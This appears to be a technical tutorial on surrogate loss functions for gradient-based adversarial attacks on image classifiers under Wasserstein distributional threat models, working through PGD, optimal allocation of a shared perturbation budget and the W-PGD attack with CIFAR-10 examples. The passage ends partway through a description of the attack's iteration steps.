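# Loss functions for adversarial attacks under distributional threat models

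## Attack losses and the two ways of limiting an attacker

An adversarial attack makes small changes to the inputs of a machine-learning classifier so that the classifier misclassifies them. To measure robustness, evaluators limit how much an attacker may change the inputs, attack a test set, and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right. The count depends on the threat model, which states the changes that the attacker may make, and on the loss function, a number that the attack tries to increase as it searches for a successful change. Most robustness tests give every input the same limit. A distributional threat model sets one limit for the whole dataset, so the attacker can allot more change to some inputs than to others, and the loss function then affects how much each input receives.

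### Scores, margins and errors

The example used here is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (cats, dogs, ships and so on). Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. Image files store these numbers as integers from 0 to 255. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) scale them to lie between 0 and 1, so the natural unit for a change is 1/255. They run their attacks on the 10,000 test images.

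For each photograph the classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Take a photograph of a cat with a logit of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog", 1 for "frog" and 0 for the other seven classes. The softmax function turns logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The denominator here is 84.4, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.65, "dog" 0.24, "frog" 0.03 and each remaining class 0.01.

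The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, in this case 4 − 3 = 1. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The zero-one loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as an error, so its loss is 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative. The average zero-one loss over a test set is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

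Adversarial accuracy is the lowest accuracy (strictly, the infimum) over all the attacked datasets that the threat model allows. For neural networks, this minimum is usually infeasible to compute. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding the worst-case change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit. A real attack produces one allowed dataset, and the accuracy on it can equal the minimum or lie above it, so a weak attack makes a classifier look better than it is. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) makes this point by describing the accuracy under any attack as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

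### Why an attack needs a surrogate loss

Attacks on neural networks mostly follow gradients, and the zero-one loss has no useful gradient to follow. A gradient lists, for each of the 3,072 numbers, how fast the loss changes when that number rises slightly. A slight change to one pixel might cut the cat's margin from 1 to 0.999, but the prediction is still "cat" and the zero-one loss is still 0, so every entry of the gradient is zero. The same is true everywhere except on the boundary between two predictions, where the loss jumps and has no gradient. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives this discontinuity as the reason why practitioners replace the zero-one loss with a smoother function, called a surrogate loss.

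Two surrogates are common. With $y$ as the true class, they are

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The first is the cross-entropy loss, and the second is the margin loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed. For the cat, they equal 0.44 and −1. If a small change to the photograph lowers the "cat" logit from 4 to 3.9 and leaves the others alone, the cross-entropy loss rises to 0.47 and the margin loss to −0.9, while the zero-one loss stays the same. The surrogates therefore increase as the attack gets closer to causing an error, long before the error happens.

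A high surrogate loss does not guarantee an error, though. Robey and colleagues construct a counterexample, which can be reproduced with ten classes. At point A the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight classes 0.10 each. The prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 2.21. At point B the true class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, yet the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who can reach both points and maximises cross-entropy will choose A and miss the error. The margin loss avoids this because it is positive only when the classifier is wrong. Robey and colleagues prove that an exact maximiser of the margin loss finds an error whenever the threat model permits one. Nobody can maximise it exactly on a deep network, so the result supports using the margin loss as the target but does not guarantee that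 any particular attack will succeed.

In practice an attack can use both kinds of loss. Gowal and colleagues describe a procedure that computes gradients from the surrogate loss but uses the zero-one loss to decide whether to keep each point it visits. The procedure can stop as soon as it finds a misclassified point.

### One step of the pointwise attack

Under the pointwise threat model, the attacker may move each input by at most a radius δ, independently of the others. For images, evaluators often measure the move in the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, reports CIFAR-10 results at δ = 8/255 in this norm, so the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to 8 units on the 0-to-255 scale.

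The usual attack in this setting is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name has stuck although the attack climbs). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the current version of the photograph, α is the step size, sgn replaces each gradient entry with its sign, and Π projects the result back into the allowed region.

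For a small displacement $d$, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_j g_j d_j$, where $g_j$ is the $j$-th entry of the gradient. If no $d_j$ may exceed α in size, each term is largest when $d_j$ is α times the sign of $g_j$, so the size of $g_j$ doesn't matter.

Three of the cat's 3,072 numbers show the step at work, with α = 2 and δ = 8 in units of 1/255:

| Original value | Current value | Sign of gradient | After the step | Allowed range | After projection |
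|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 107 | + | 109 | 92 to 108 | 108 |
| 60 | 57 | − | 55 | 52 to 68 | 55 |
| 3 | 1 | − | −1 | 0 to 11 | 0 |

The first number moves outside the radius, so it is reset to 108. The third would fall below the valid pixel range, so it is set to 0.

An attack repeats this step many times, commonly from a random starting point inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. However, the conjecture looks too optimistic for PGD as people ordinarily run it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and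 Hein, 2020) reports cases where PGD greatly overestimates robustness, attributes them partly to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and proposes AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, as a minimum test.

The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the cat's loss by a thousand would not change it. The scale of the loss matters only when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

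### One limit for the whole dataset

Suppose the test set holds just two photographs, the cat and a ship. The classifier gets the cat wrong once the attacker moves it by 2 units in the right direction, and the ship once the attacker moves it by 10. With a pointwise radius of 8, the attacker defeats the classifier on the cat but not on the ship, so adversarial accuracy is 50%. The attacker can't use the 6 units left over on the cat to move the ship further. Under a distributional threat model, the attacker may move the ship by more than 8 if the cat moves by less, provided the attacked dataset as a whole stays close enough to the original.

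Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, and Sinha and colleagues both framed attacks on neural networks this way to train more robust classifiers. Bai and colleagues later built an attack for the distributional threat model, after noticing that even the papers that used this model to motivate training tested their classifiers with pointwise attacks.

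"Close enough" needs a definition, and the Wasserstein distance supplies it. Treat a dataset as $N$ labelled points, each with weight $1/N$. A transport plan states how much weight $\pi_{ij}$ travels from original point $i$ to attacked point $j$. The cost of a trip is the distance between the two images if their labels agree, and infinity if the labels differ. Because of the infinite cost, the attacker can alter the photograph of the cat but cannot relabel it as a dog. For finite $p \geq 1$, the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ between the original dataset $P$ and the attacked dataset $Q$ is

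$$W_p(P,Q) = \left( \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij} \, d(z_i, z'_j)^p \right)^{1/p}$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the labelled points, $d$ is the cost just described, and the minimum runs over all plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. The threat model permits every $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q) \leq \delta$.

An attack normally moves each image $x_i$ to a single new image $x'_i$. Sending each original image to its own attacked version is one possible plan, so the attacked dataset is certainly allowed if

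$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert^p \leq \delta^p$$

The Wasserstein distance can be smaller than this sum. If an attacker turned one cat photograph into a second one and the second into the first, both would have moved a long way, but the distance would be zero. The dataset would be unchanged, so the attacker would gain nothing.

For the cat and the ship, only one plan has a finite cost, since their labels differ. Displacements of 2 and 10 give $W_2 = \sqrt{(4 + 100)/2} \approx 7.2$. That is within the radius of 8, so both photographs are misclassified and adversarial accuracy falls from 50% to 0%. This result depends on the order $p$. The same displacements give a distance of 6 at $p = 1$ and 7.96 at $p = 3$, both within the radius, but 8.41 at $p = 4$, which exceeds it. The distance is 9.33 at $p = 10$ and approaches 10, the larger displacement, as $p$ grows.

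At $p = \infty$, the constraint limits the largest displacement instead of an average. $W_\infty$ is the smallest distance $s$ for which some plan moves no weight further than $s$, so requiring $W_\infty \leq \delta$ means that no input moves by more than $\delta$, as in the pointwise threat model. Staib and Jegelka prove that, at the same radius, the worst average loss under the distributional model is at least as high as under the pointwise model for every $p$, and that the two are equal at $p = \infty$. In their argument, a pointwise attacker moves every input to the worst point within $\delta$ of it. The average of the displacements raised to the power $p$ is then at most $\delta^p$, so a distributional attacker may make the same moves. At $p = \infty$, the distributional attacker can do no more than the pointwise one. Applied to the zero-one loss, the argument shows that distributional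 adversarial accuracy can never exceed pointwise adversarial accuracy at the same radius.

Their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fit the theory. As they raised $p$ from 2 to 7 during training, the displacement limits for individual images clustered more tightly around the common radius of 0.1.

With a surrogate loss $L$, the distributional attacker maximises the average of $L(x'_i, y_i)$ over all $N$ images subject to the shared constraint above. (The Wasserstein distance would also let the attacker split one image's weight between two destinations. Staib and Jegelka show that, for a loss of bounded slope, this increases the average loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.) Under the pointwise model, the same task splits into $N$ separate searches, and the loss only has to rank different versions of the same photograph. With a shared budget, the attacker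 has to use the loss to compare a unit of movement on the cat with a unit of movement on the ship.

Two losses can have gradients that point the same way on every photograph and still differ widely in how much a unit of movement raises the loss on one photograph compared with another. For a classifier with two classes, cross-entropy reduces to $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, and its gradient is the gradient of the margin loss multiplied by $1/(1 + e^m)$. This factor is always positive, so a pointwise sign step is the same under either loss. But the factor is 0.27 for a photograph with margin 1 and 0.0067 for one with margin 5. If the two margins fall equally fast as the pixels change, a unit of movement raises the margin loss by the same amount on both photographs, but it raises cross-entropy about 40 times as much on the first as on the second.

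In W-PGD, the attack of Bai and colleagues, the step for each input depends on the size of its gradient, so a difference of this kind changes how far each input moves. The best allocation of the shared budget depends on how far each input is from an error, which no surrogate loss measures directly. A loss that does well in pointwise tests may therefore direct much of the budget to inputs where it produces no errors. Evaluators need to find out which loss directs the budget to inputs where it does produce errors.

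## Setting the distributional threat model and finding the ideal use of the budget

To judge how well a loss divides the budget, an evaluator needs to know the best division. That division depends on the norm that measures a change to a single image, the Wasserstein order $p$, and the radius δ.

### Norm, order and radius

Under the maximum norm, an attacker who has changed one number in an image by 8/255 can change all the others by as much without increasing the distance from the original image. The other common choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, under which every changed number adds to the distance. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 allows a change of 2.3/255 to every number, or 127.5/255 to just one. A radius is meaningful only once the evaluator names the norm, because changing every number by 8/255 produces a distance of 8/255 in the maximum norm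 and 1.74 in the Euclidean norm. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues vary the radius from 1/255 to 10/255 for the maximum norm and from 1/16 to 10/16 for the Euclidean norm.

Bai and colleagues describe the order $p$ as an index of the attacker's flexibility among images, just as the norm sets the flexibility among pixels. An attacker who perturbs only one image can move it by $N^{1/p}\delta$. For $N = 10{,}000$ images and a radius of $\delta = 8/255$, that is 20/255 at $p = 10$, 800/255 at $p = 2$ and 80,000/255 at $p = 1$. No pixel can change by more than 255/255, so at $p = 1$ or $p = 2$ the budget does not limit the change to a single image.

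The attacker could even replace some photographs outright. Any two photographs are at most 1 apart in the maximum norm, so the budget lets the attacker replace a share $\delta^p$ of the test set, which is 3.1% (313 images) at $p = 1$ and 0.1% (9 images) at $p = 2$. The labels stay the same, so if the attacker replaces a cat with a ship, the classifier's answer of "ship" counts as an error. An ideal attacker can usually cause errors with smaller changes and won't replace whole photographs, but a distributional test can still count changes that an ordinary pointwise test would rule out.

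### Taking the cheapest errors first

Suppose the attacker knows the distance to error of every image, and call it $d_i$ for image $i$. The zero-one loss gives no credit for partial progress, and none for going further than necessary. Only two moves make sense: leave the image where it is, or take it by the shortest route to the boundary, where a tie already counts as an error. The attacker may also split an image's weight and send only part of it to the boundary. With $v_i$ as the part sent, the attacker's problem is

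$$\max_{0 \leq v_i \leq 1} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N v_i \, d_i^{\,p} \leq \delta^p$$

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) identifies this as a fractional knapsack problem. Its version limits the expected cost of movement, and it becomes the version above when the cost is the distance raised to the power $p$.

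In a fractional knapsack problem, someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible items, and does best by taking the items with the most value per unit of capacity first. Every image here has the same value, one error, so the attacker takes the nearest images first until the budget runs out. If an attack moved a far image while a nearer one stayed correct, switching to the nearer image would produce the same number of errors with less of the budget. Images that the classifier already gets wrong have a distance of zero and use none of the budget.

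This order is the same for every finite $p$, but an image twice as far away uses twice as much of the budget at $p = 1$ and four times as much at $p = 2$.

In this example, ten images have distances to error of 0, 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 18 and 25, and the radius is 8, all in units of 1/255. Accuracy before the attack is 80%. The table shows how far the ideal attack moves each image.

| Distance to error | Move at p = ∞ | Move at p = 2 | Move at p = 1 |
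|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two images) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 0 | 18, for 49% of the weight | 18 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 25, for 52% of the weight |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | **15.1%** | **4.8%** |

At $p = 2$ the total budget is 10 × 8² = 640. The six nearest correct images use 9 + 25 + 49 + 81 + 121 + 196 = 481, which leaves 159. The image at distance 18 needs 324, so the remaining budget covers 49% of it. At $p = 1$ the total budget is 80. The seven nearest correct images use 67, and the remaining 13 covers 52% of the 25 needed for the next image.

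Moving 49% of a photograph means keeping two copies in the attacked dataset, a moved one that counts as 0.49 of an image and an unmoved one that counts as 0.51. If the evaluator forbids this, accuracy is 20% at $p = 2$ and 10% at $p = 1$. The attacker should still take images in the same order, because each one counts equally. The greedy rule splits at most one image, so forbidding splits changes accuracy by less than $1/N$. This difference matters with ten images but is less than 0.01 percentage points with 10,000.

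PGD would use the same budget badly. Suppose it moves all ten images by the full 8 units, as sign steps tend to do. At $p = 2$ this uses the whole budget of 640. Of that, 128 goes to two images that were already misclassified, 192 to three images that needed only 83, and 320 to five images that stay correct, so accuracy is 50%. The ideal attack uses 83 on the same three images and the remaining 557 on the images at distances 9, 11, 14 and 18.

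Bai and colleagues have a similar intuition that an effective attack should perturb images far from the boundary more and leave misclassified ones alone. The knapsack solution follows this pattern up to a cut-off distance (18 in this case) and leaves images beyond it unchanged. An attacker who ignored the cut-off and started with the image at 25 would use 625 of the budget of 640 on it. The remaining 15 would cover the image at 3 and about a quarter of the one at 5. Accuracy would then be 58%, which is worse for the attacker than the plain pointwise result.

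Le and colleagues note that exact distances can be difficult to compute for nonlinear classifiers, so an attack on a real network has to work from the nearest errors it can find.

### A price for the budget

Suppose instead that the attacker has no fixed budget but pays for movement. Each error earns 1, and each unit of $d^p$ costs $t$. Moving image $i$ to the boundary then yields a profit of $1 - t\,d_i^{\,p}$, which is positive only if $d_i$ is below $t^{-1/p}$. A single price for the whole dataset therefore fixes a single cut-off distance. Using a duality theorem of Blanchet and Murthy, Ho-Nguyen and Wright express the worst-case error rate under the original budget as

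$$\inf_{t > 0} \left\{ t\,\delta^p + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max\left(0,\; 1 - t\,d_i^{\,p}\right) \right\}$$

In the example at $p = 2$, the lowest value occurs at $t = 1/324$, where the penalty for attacking the image at 18 equals the gain. The budget term is 64/324 = 0.198 and the average net gain is 0.652. They add up to 0.849, the same error rate that the greedy rule gave.

The Lagrange multiplier also estimates how much a small increase in budget would lower accuracy. Raising the radius from 8 to 9 adds 9² − 8² = 17 to the average budget per image, so accuracy should fall by 17/324, or 5.2 percentage points, from 15.1% to 9.8%. The true figure is 9.9%, because the last few units of budget go to the image at distance 25, where each unit lowers accuracy less.

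Every other $t \ge 0$ gives a value at or above the true error rate. At $t = 1/400$ the formula gives 0.859, which proves that no allowed attack can push the error rate above 85.9%. The proof also works if the evaluator has only lower bounds on the distances, since understating a distance never lowers the result. Distances found by an attack can't be used as lower bounds, because they may be too large.

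Sinha and colleagues build their training method on this kind of price. They drop the fixed radius and, for each image separately, maximise the loss minus a penalty γ times the cost of the move:

$$\phi_\gamma(x, y) = \sup_{x'} \left\{ L(x', y) - \gamma \,\lVert x' - x \rVert^p \right\}$$

With the zero-one loss in place of $L$, this maximum is $\max(0, 1 - \gamma\,d_i^{\,p})$, so γ plays the part of $t$. (Their own theorem assumes a continuous loss, which the zero-one loss is not. The result that Ho-Nguyen and Wright use does cover it.)

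Once γ is fixed, an attacker can process the images one at a time, but the radius only becomes known afterwards. At $p = 2$, any γ between 1/324 and 1/196 makes the attacker move every image up to the one at distance 14, which gives a radius of 6.9. Any γ between 1/625 and 1/324 also includes the image at 18, and the radius jumps to 9.0. To get a radius of exactly 8, the attacker has to set γ to 1/324 and then use the budget to decide how much of the image at 18 to move. The jumps are much smaller with 10,000 images, but the attacker still has to search for the right γ.

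Staib and Jegelka keep the budget as a constraint partly because they know of no formula that gives the penalty for a chosen radius. They also point out that, with the maximum norm, the gradient of the penalty usually involves only the number that has changed most. As a result, $k$ steps alter roughly $k$ of an image's numbers, whereas the worst change usually alters all of them.

### Comparing the threat models and choosing the settings

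Bai and colleagues call the distributional threat model "strictly stronger" than the pointwise one at finite $p$, citing Staib and Jegelka. The cited proof shows only that the distributional model is at least as strong. The claim of strictness is false for some losses, such as a constant loss, which has the same value under both models.

For accuracy, the knapsack solution shows when the claim holds. A pointwise attacker defeats the classifier on every image with $d_i \leq \delta$. Each of these images uses at most $\delta^p$ of the budget, so at least the share for the images that stay correct is left over. A distributional attacker can use this surplus on another image, so distributional accuracy is strictly lower whenever some image is still correct and has a finite distance to error. No such image exists for a classifier that answers "cat" to everything, because no change to a photograph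 of a cat will make it wrong. If the evaluator forbids splitting, the surplus may also be too small to defeat the classifier on a whole image, as with two images at distances 2 and 100.

The difference is often large, and in relative terms it is largest when the radius is small. Suppose the distances to error are spread evenly, with a share $h$ of the test set in each unit of distance. A pointwise attacker then causes errors on a share $h\delta$. A distributional attacker reaches the cut-off distance $c$ at which the budget runs out:

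$$\int_0^c h\,s^p\,ds = \frac{h\,c^{\,p+1}}{p+1} = \delta^p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c}{\delta} = \left(\frac{p+1}{h\delta}\right)^{1/(p+1)}$$

If the pointwise attacker succeeds on 10% of the images, the distributional attacker succeeds on 31% at $p = 2$ and 45% at $p = 1$. If the pointwise attacker succeeds on only 1%, the distributional attacker succeeds on 6.7% at $p = 2$ and 14% at $p = 1$. When few images lie near the boundary, most of the budget is left over for images further out.

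Real networks show differences of a similar size. Le and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 84.59% of the clean test images correctly. At a radius of 8/255, the lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached was 55.54% at $p = \infty$, 25.19% at $p = 2$ and 12.89% at $p = 1$. On a network for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the lowest accuracies at a radius of 4/255 were 25.26%, 2.65% and 0.00% for the same values of $p$. An accuracy of zero makes classifiers hard to compare, because two classifiers at zero look equally bad even if one has much larger distances to error.

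The usual pointwise radii are therefore too severe for some tests at $p = 1$. In the ten-image example, the attacker needs a radius of 7 to reduce accuracy to 50% at $p = \infty$, but only 2.9 at $p = 2$ and 1.5 at $p = 1$. Keeping δ at 8/255 for every $p$ makes the tests differ greatly in severity. That is fine for showing how much the attacker gains by dividing the budget unevenly among images, but misleading if a reader takes the radius as a measure of difficulty.

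Each order has something in its favour:

- $p = \infty$ allows comparison with published pointwise results, and it is the only order that limits every image to δ.
- $p = 1$ is the easiest to explain, since the budget is simply an average displacement, but it also allows the most extreme changes to single images.
- $p = 2$ charges more for large moves and has a mathematical advantage that Sinha and colleagues exploit. If the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate, subtracting a large enough multiple of the squared Euclidean distance leaves a function with a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. An unsquared distance has no curvature along a straight line away from the image, so it can't do this.

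The advantage at $p = 2$ is limited to small or moderate radii and to smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks. Still, using $p = 2$ alongside $p = \infty$ seems a sensible default. The available tools also suit this choice, since Bai and colleagues mainly consider these two orders and most of their theory requires $p > 1$. Whatever the order, the evaluator should report the largest displacement along with the accuracy, so that readers can judge whether the labels still fit the altered images.

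### Whether a shared budget describes a real threat

The shared budget is hard to defend as a description of an attacker. Someone who alters photographs to get them past a classifier has to keep each one believable, because a reviewer who spots one heavily altered image will be suspicious even if the others in the same upload barely changed. The attacker also needs the whole dataset in advance to rank the images by distance, and Bai and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution. A shared budget would make sense against a defender who monitors only the average change across a batch of images, which is possible but unusual.

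Data shift is the other common motive. Sinha and colleagues mention both adversarial attacks and changes in the data source, and they prefer the Wasserstein distance because it allows nearby datasets to contain images that the original lacks. Staib and Jegelka argue that if the full population of images, including unseen ones, lies within a distance $\delta_1$ of the sample, then a model that is robust within $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ of the sample also withstands pointwise attacks of radius $\delta_2$ on the population.

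The argument is valid, but it is of little use at the radii used for attacks. To get from the population to the sample, each new photograph has to be moved to some photograph in the sample, and two different photographs nearly always differ by far more than 8/255 in at least one of their 3,072 numbers. So $\delta_1$ alone would exceed the radius. Relabelling also has infinite cost, so a dataset with slightly more cats and fewer dogs is infinitely far away, even though this is among the most ordinary shifts.

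An attack result also does not guarantee a minimum accuracy on the shifted data. If those data did lie within the radius, accuracy on them could not fall below the worst-case accuracy. But an attack gives only an upper estimate of the worst case, so accuracy on the shifted data could be lower than the evaluator measured.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) makes a related criticism of training, arguing that Wasserstein methods still overfit because they ignore statistical error, the mismatch between a finite sample and its population. It proposes keeping the Wasserstein distance for adversarial noise and adding a separate allowance for statistical error, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

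The distributional test is easier to justify as a summary of the distances to error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case error rate stays at or below a share ρ exactly when moving the share ρ of the dataset closest to error would take at least the whole budget. The result therefore depends on how far the vulnerable images are from error, not just on how many lie within δ. For example, suppose a second classifier has distances of 0, 0, 3, 5 and 7, followed by five images at 30. It has the same pointwise accuracy as the classifier above, 50% at a radius of 8, but at $p = 2$ its distributional accuracy is 44%, compared with 15% for the first.

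An evaluator could learn the same thing by running pointwise tests at many radii. The curve of pointwise accuracy against radius gives the share of images at each distance, and those shares determine the distributional accuracy for every $p$. When the distances are exact, distributional accuracy only summarizes this curve in one number, and the order $p$ sets how much the farther images count.

### Threat models with similar names

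Several attacks and training methods have "Wasserstein" or "distributional" in their names but don't share a budget among images, so their results don't belong in the same table as the ones above.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, use the Wasserstein distance between the pixels of two images. They treat brightness as material that the attacker moves from pixel to pixel, and the distance depends on how much moves and how far. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a small change under this distance, although it can change individual pixel values a great deal. Each image has its own limit, so the threat model is pointwise, with an unusual measure of displacement. Sinkhorn is an algorithm for transport problems, and its name appears in both pointwise and distributional attacks. Le and colleagues mention Partial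 Sinkhorn, a 2026 attack by Bertolace and colleagues that uses a transport budget for the whole dataset at $p = 1$.

In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) learn a probability distribution of perturbations for each input and train the classifier against samples from it. These perturbations all stay within that input's own radius, so any budget left over from an image that is easy to attack can't be used on a harder one.

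*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) comes closer, because it treats the attacked data as one distribution and lets the inputs influence the direction of each other's updates. But it still holds every input to the same radius instead of letting them share a budget, and its results measure pointwise adversarial accuracy.

"Distributionally robust" can also refer to methods that keep the images fixed and change how often each one occurs. These methods measure the change with an $f$-divergence, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An attacker with a limit on this divergence could raise the error rate by giving more weight to images that the classifier already gets wrong.

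## How a gradient attack divides the budget among inputs

The ideal attack spends its budget on images in order of their distance to misclassification. A gradient attack can compute only how steeply the surrogate loss rises at each image, not this distance, so it divides the budget according to that slope. Bai and colleagues' W-PGD attack does this with a formula that maximises the average loss when the radius is very small.

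### The worst case at a small radius

A small sign step of size $s$ raises the loss by about $s$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, the most that a step of that size in the maximum norm can achieve. Under the Euclidean norm, the best step follows the gradient itself and raises the loss by about $s$ times the gradient's Euclidean length. In both cases, the factor multiplying $s$ is the dual norm of the gradient. Below, $g_i$ denotes this dual norm at image $i$, called the gradient norm for short.

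If the attacker moves each image by $s_i$ in its best direction, the average loss rises by about $\frac{1}{N}\sum g_i s_i$. The budget limits the average of $s_i^{\,p}$ to $\delta^p$. Hölder's inequality turns this limit into a ceiling on the rise:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N g_i s_i \;\leq\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N g_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q} \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} \;\leq\; \Upsilon\,\delta$$

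Here $q$ is the number that satisfies $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and Υ (upsilon) is the first bracketed factor in the middle, an average of the gradient norms that gives extra weight to the large ones when $q > 1$. Writing $V(\delta)$ for the highest average loss within radius δ, the result is

$$V(\delta) = V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon + o(\delta)$$

where $o(\delta)$ is an error that shrinks faster than δ. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, proved a general version for optimisation problems with an uncertain data distribution, with applications in statistics and finance as well as machine learning. Bai and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers. Later work includes *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026), which carries the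 expansion beyond the first order.

Bai and colleagues assume that the loss has bounded slope, which is weaker than the bounded change of gradient that Sinha and colleagues need. They also assume $p > 1$. At $p = 1$, moving 1% of an image's weight 100 times as far uses the same budget as moving all of it. The attacker's gain can then depend on the loss far from the original image, which cannot be inferred from the gradient at that image. At $p = 2$, moving the 1% that far uses 100 times as much budget as moving the whole image, so it no longer benefits the attacker at small radii.

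Hölder's inequality becomes an equality when $s_i^{\,p}$ is proportional to $g_i^{\,q}$. Since $q/p = q - 1$, the displacement that reaches the ceiling is

$$s_i = \delta \left(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}$$

The formula also follows from a marginal argument. Moving image $i$ further raises the loss at a rate $g_i$ and uses budget at a rate proportional to $s_i^{\,p-1}$. At the best division, the ratio of these rates is the same for every image, because otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by shifting budget from one image to another. So $s_i$ is proportional to $g_i^{1/(p-1)} = g_i^{\,q-1}$.

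The formula contains the radius δ, so the attacker can set it directly instead of searching for the penalty weight that produces it. Bai and colleagues count this as an advantage over attacks that penalize movement.

### Two images with different gradients

Suppose the radius in the cat and ship example is 8, in units of 1/255, and the gradient norm is 2 for the cat and 1 for the ship.

| Order p | q | Exponent q − 1 | Υ | Cat moves | Ship moves |
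|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1.53 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.58 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.65 | 11.7 | 2.9 |

At $p = 2$, the cat image receives 80% of the budget. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and nearly all of the budget goes to the image with the largest gradient.

The attack divides the budget poorly here. The cat needs a displacement of only 2 and the ship needs 10, but at $p = 2$ the attack moves the cat five times as far as necessary and leaves the ship correctly classified. Accuracy is 50%, no better for the attacker than in the pointwise model, although the budget is large enough to misclassify both inputs.

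Multiplying only the ship's loss by four raises its gradient norm from 1 to 4, twice the cat's. At $p = 2$ the two displacements swap, so the cat moves 5.1 and the ship moves 10.1. Assuming the gradients point along the shortest routes to error, the classifier now gets both wrong. Accuracy falls from 50% to 0%, although the photographs, the classifier and the direction of every gradient are the same as before. At $p = \infty$ the exponent is zero, so both images move by 8 whatever their gradient norms, and the rescaling has no effect.

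Multiplying every image's loss by the same constant has no effect at any order, because Υ grows by the same factor. At finite $p$, the division of the budget depends on the size of each image's gradient relative to the others'.

The ideal attack moves each image by its distance to error $d_i$ if that distance is below a cut-off, and leaves the other images unmoved. For the displacement formula to reproduce this, the loss would need a gradient norm $g_i$ proportional to $d_i^{\,p-1}$ below the cut-off and zero beyond it. At $p = 2$, the ship, which is five times as far from error as the cat, would need a gradient norm five times as large. The theorem doesn't ensure that a surrogate loss behaves this way, because it concerns the highest average surrogate loss, which an attacker can reach without causing the most errors.

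### Repeating the step

A single step uses the gradient at the original image, so it becomes less reliable as the perturbation grows. Bai and colleagues report that a radius of 8/255 is already too large for the linear approximation in most of the networks they tested under the pointwise threat model. With cross-entropy, $V(0) + \delta\Upsilon$ underestimates the worst-case loss at this radius because the loss curve bends upwards. They find that the curve bends downwards with ReDLR, a loss that gives misclassified images no gradient.

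W-PGD therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradients each time. One round works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current version of every image, and its norm $g_i$.
2. Combine all $N$ norms into Υ.
3. Move each image by $\alpha\,(g_i/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$ in its best direction, where α is the step size.
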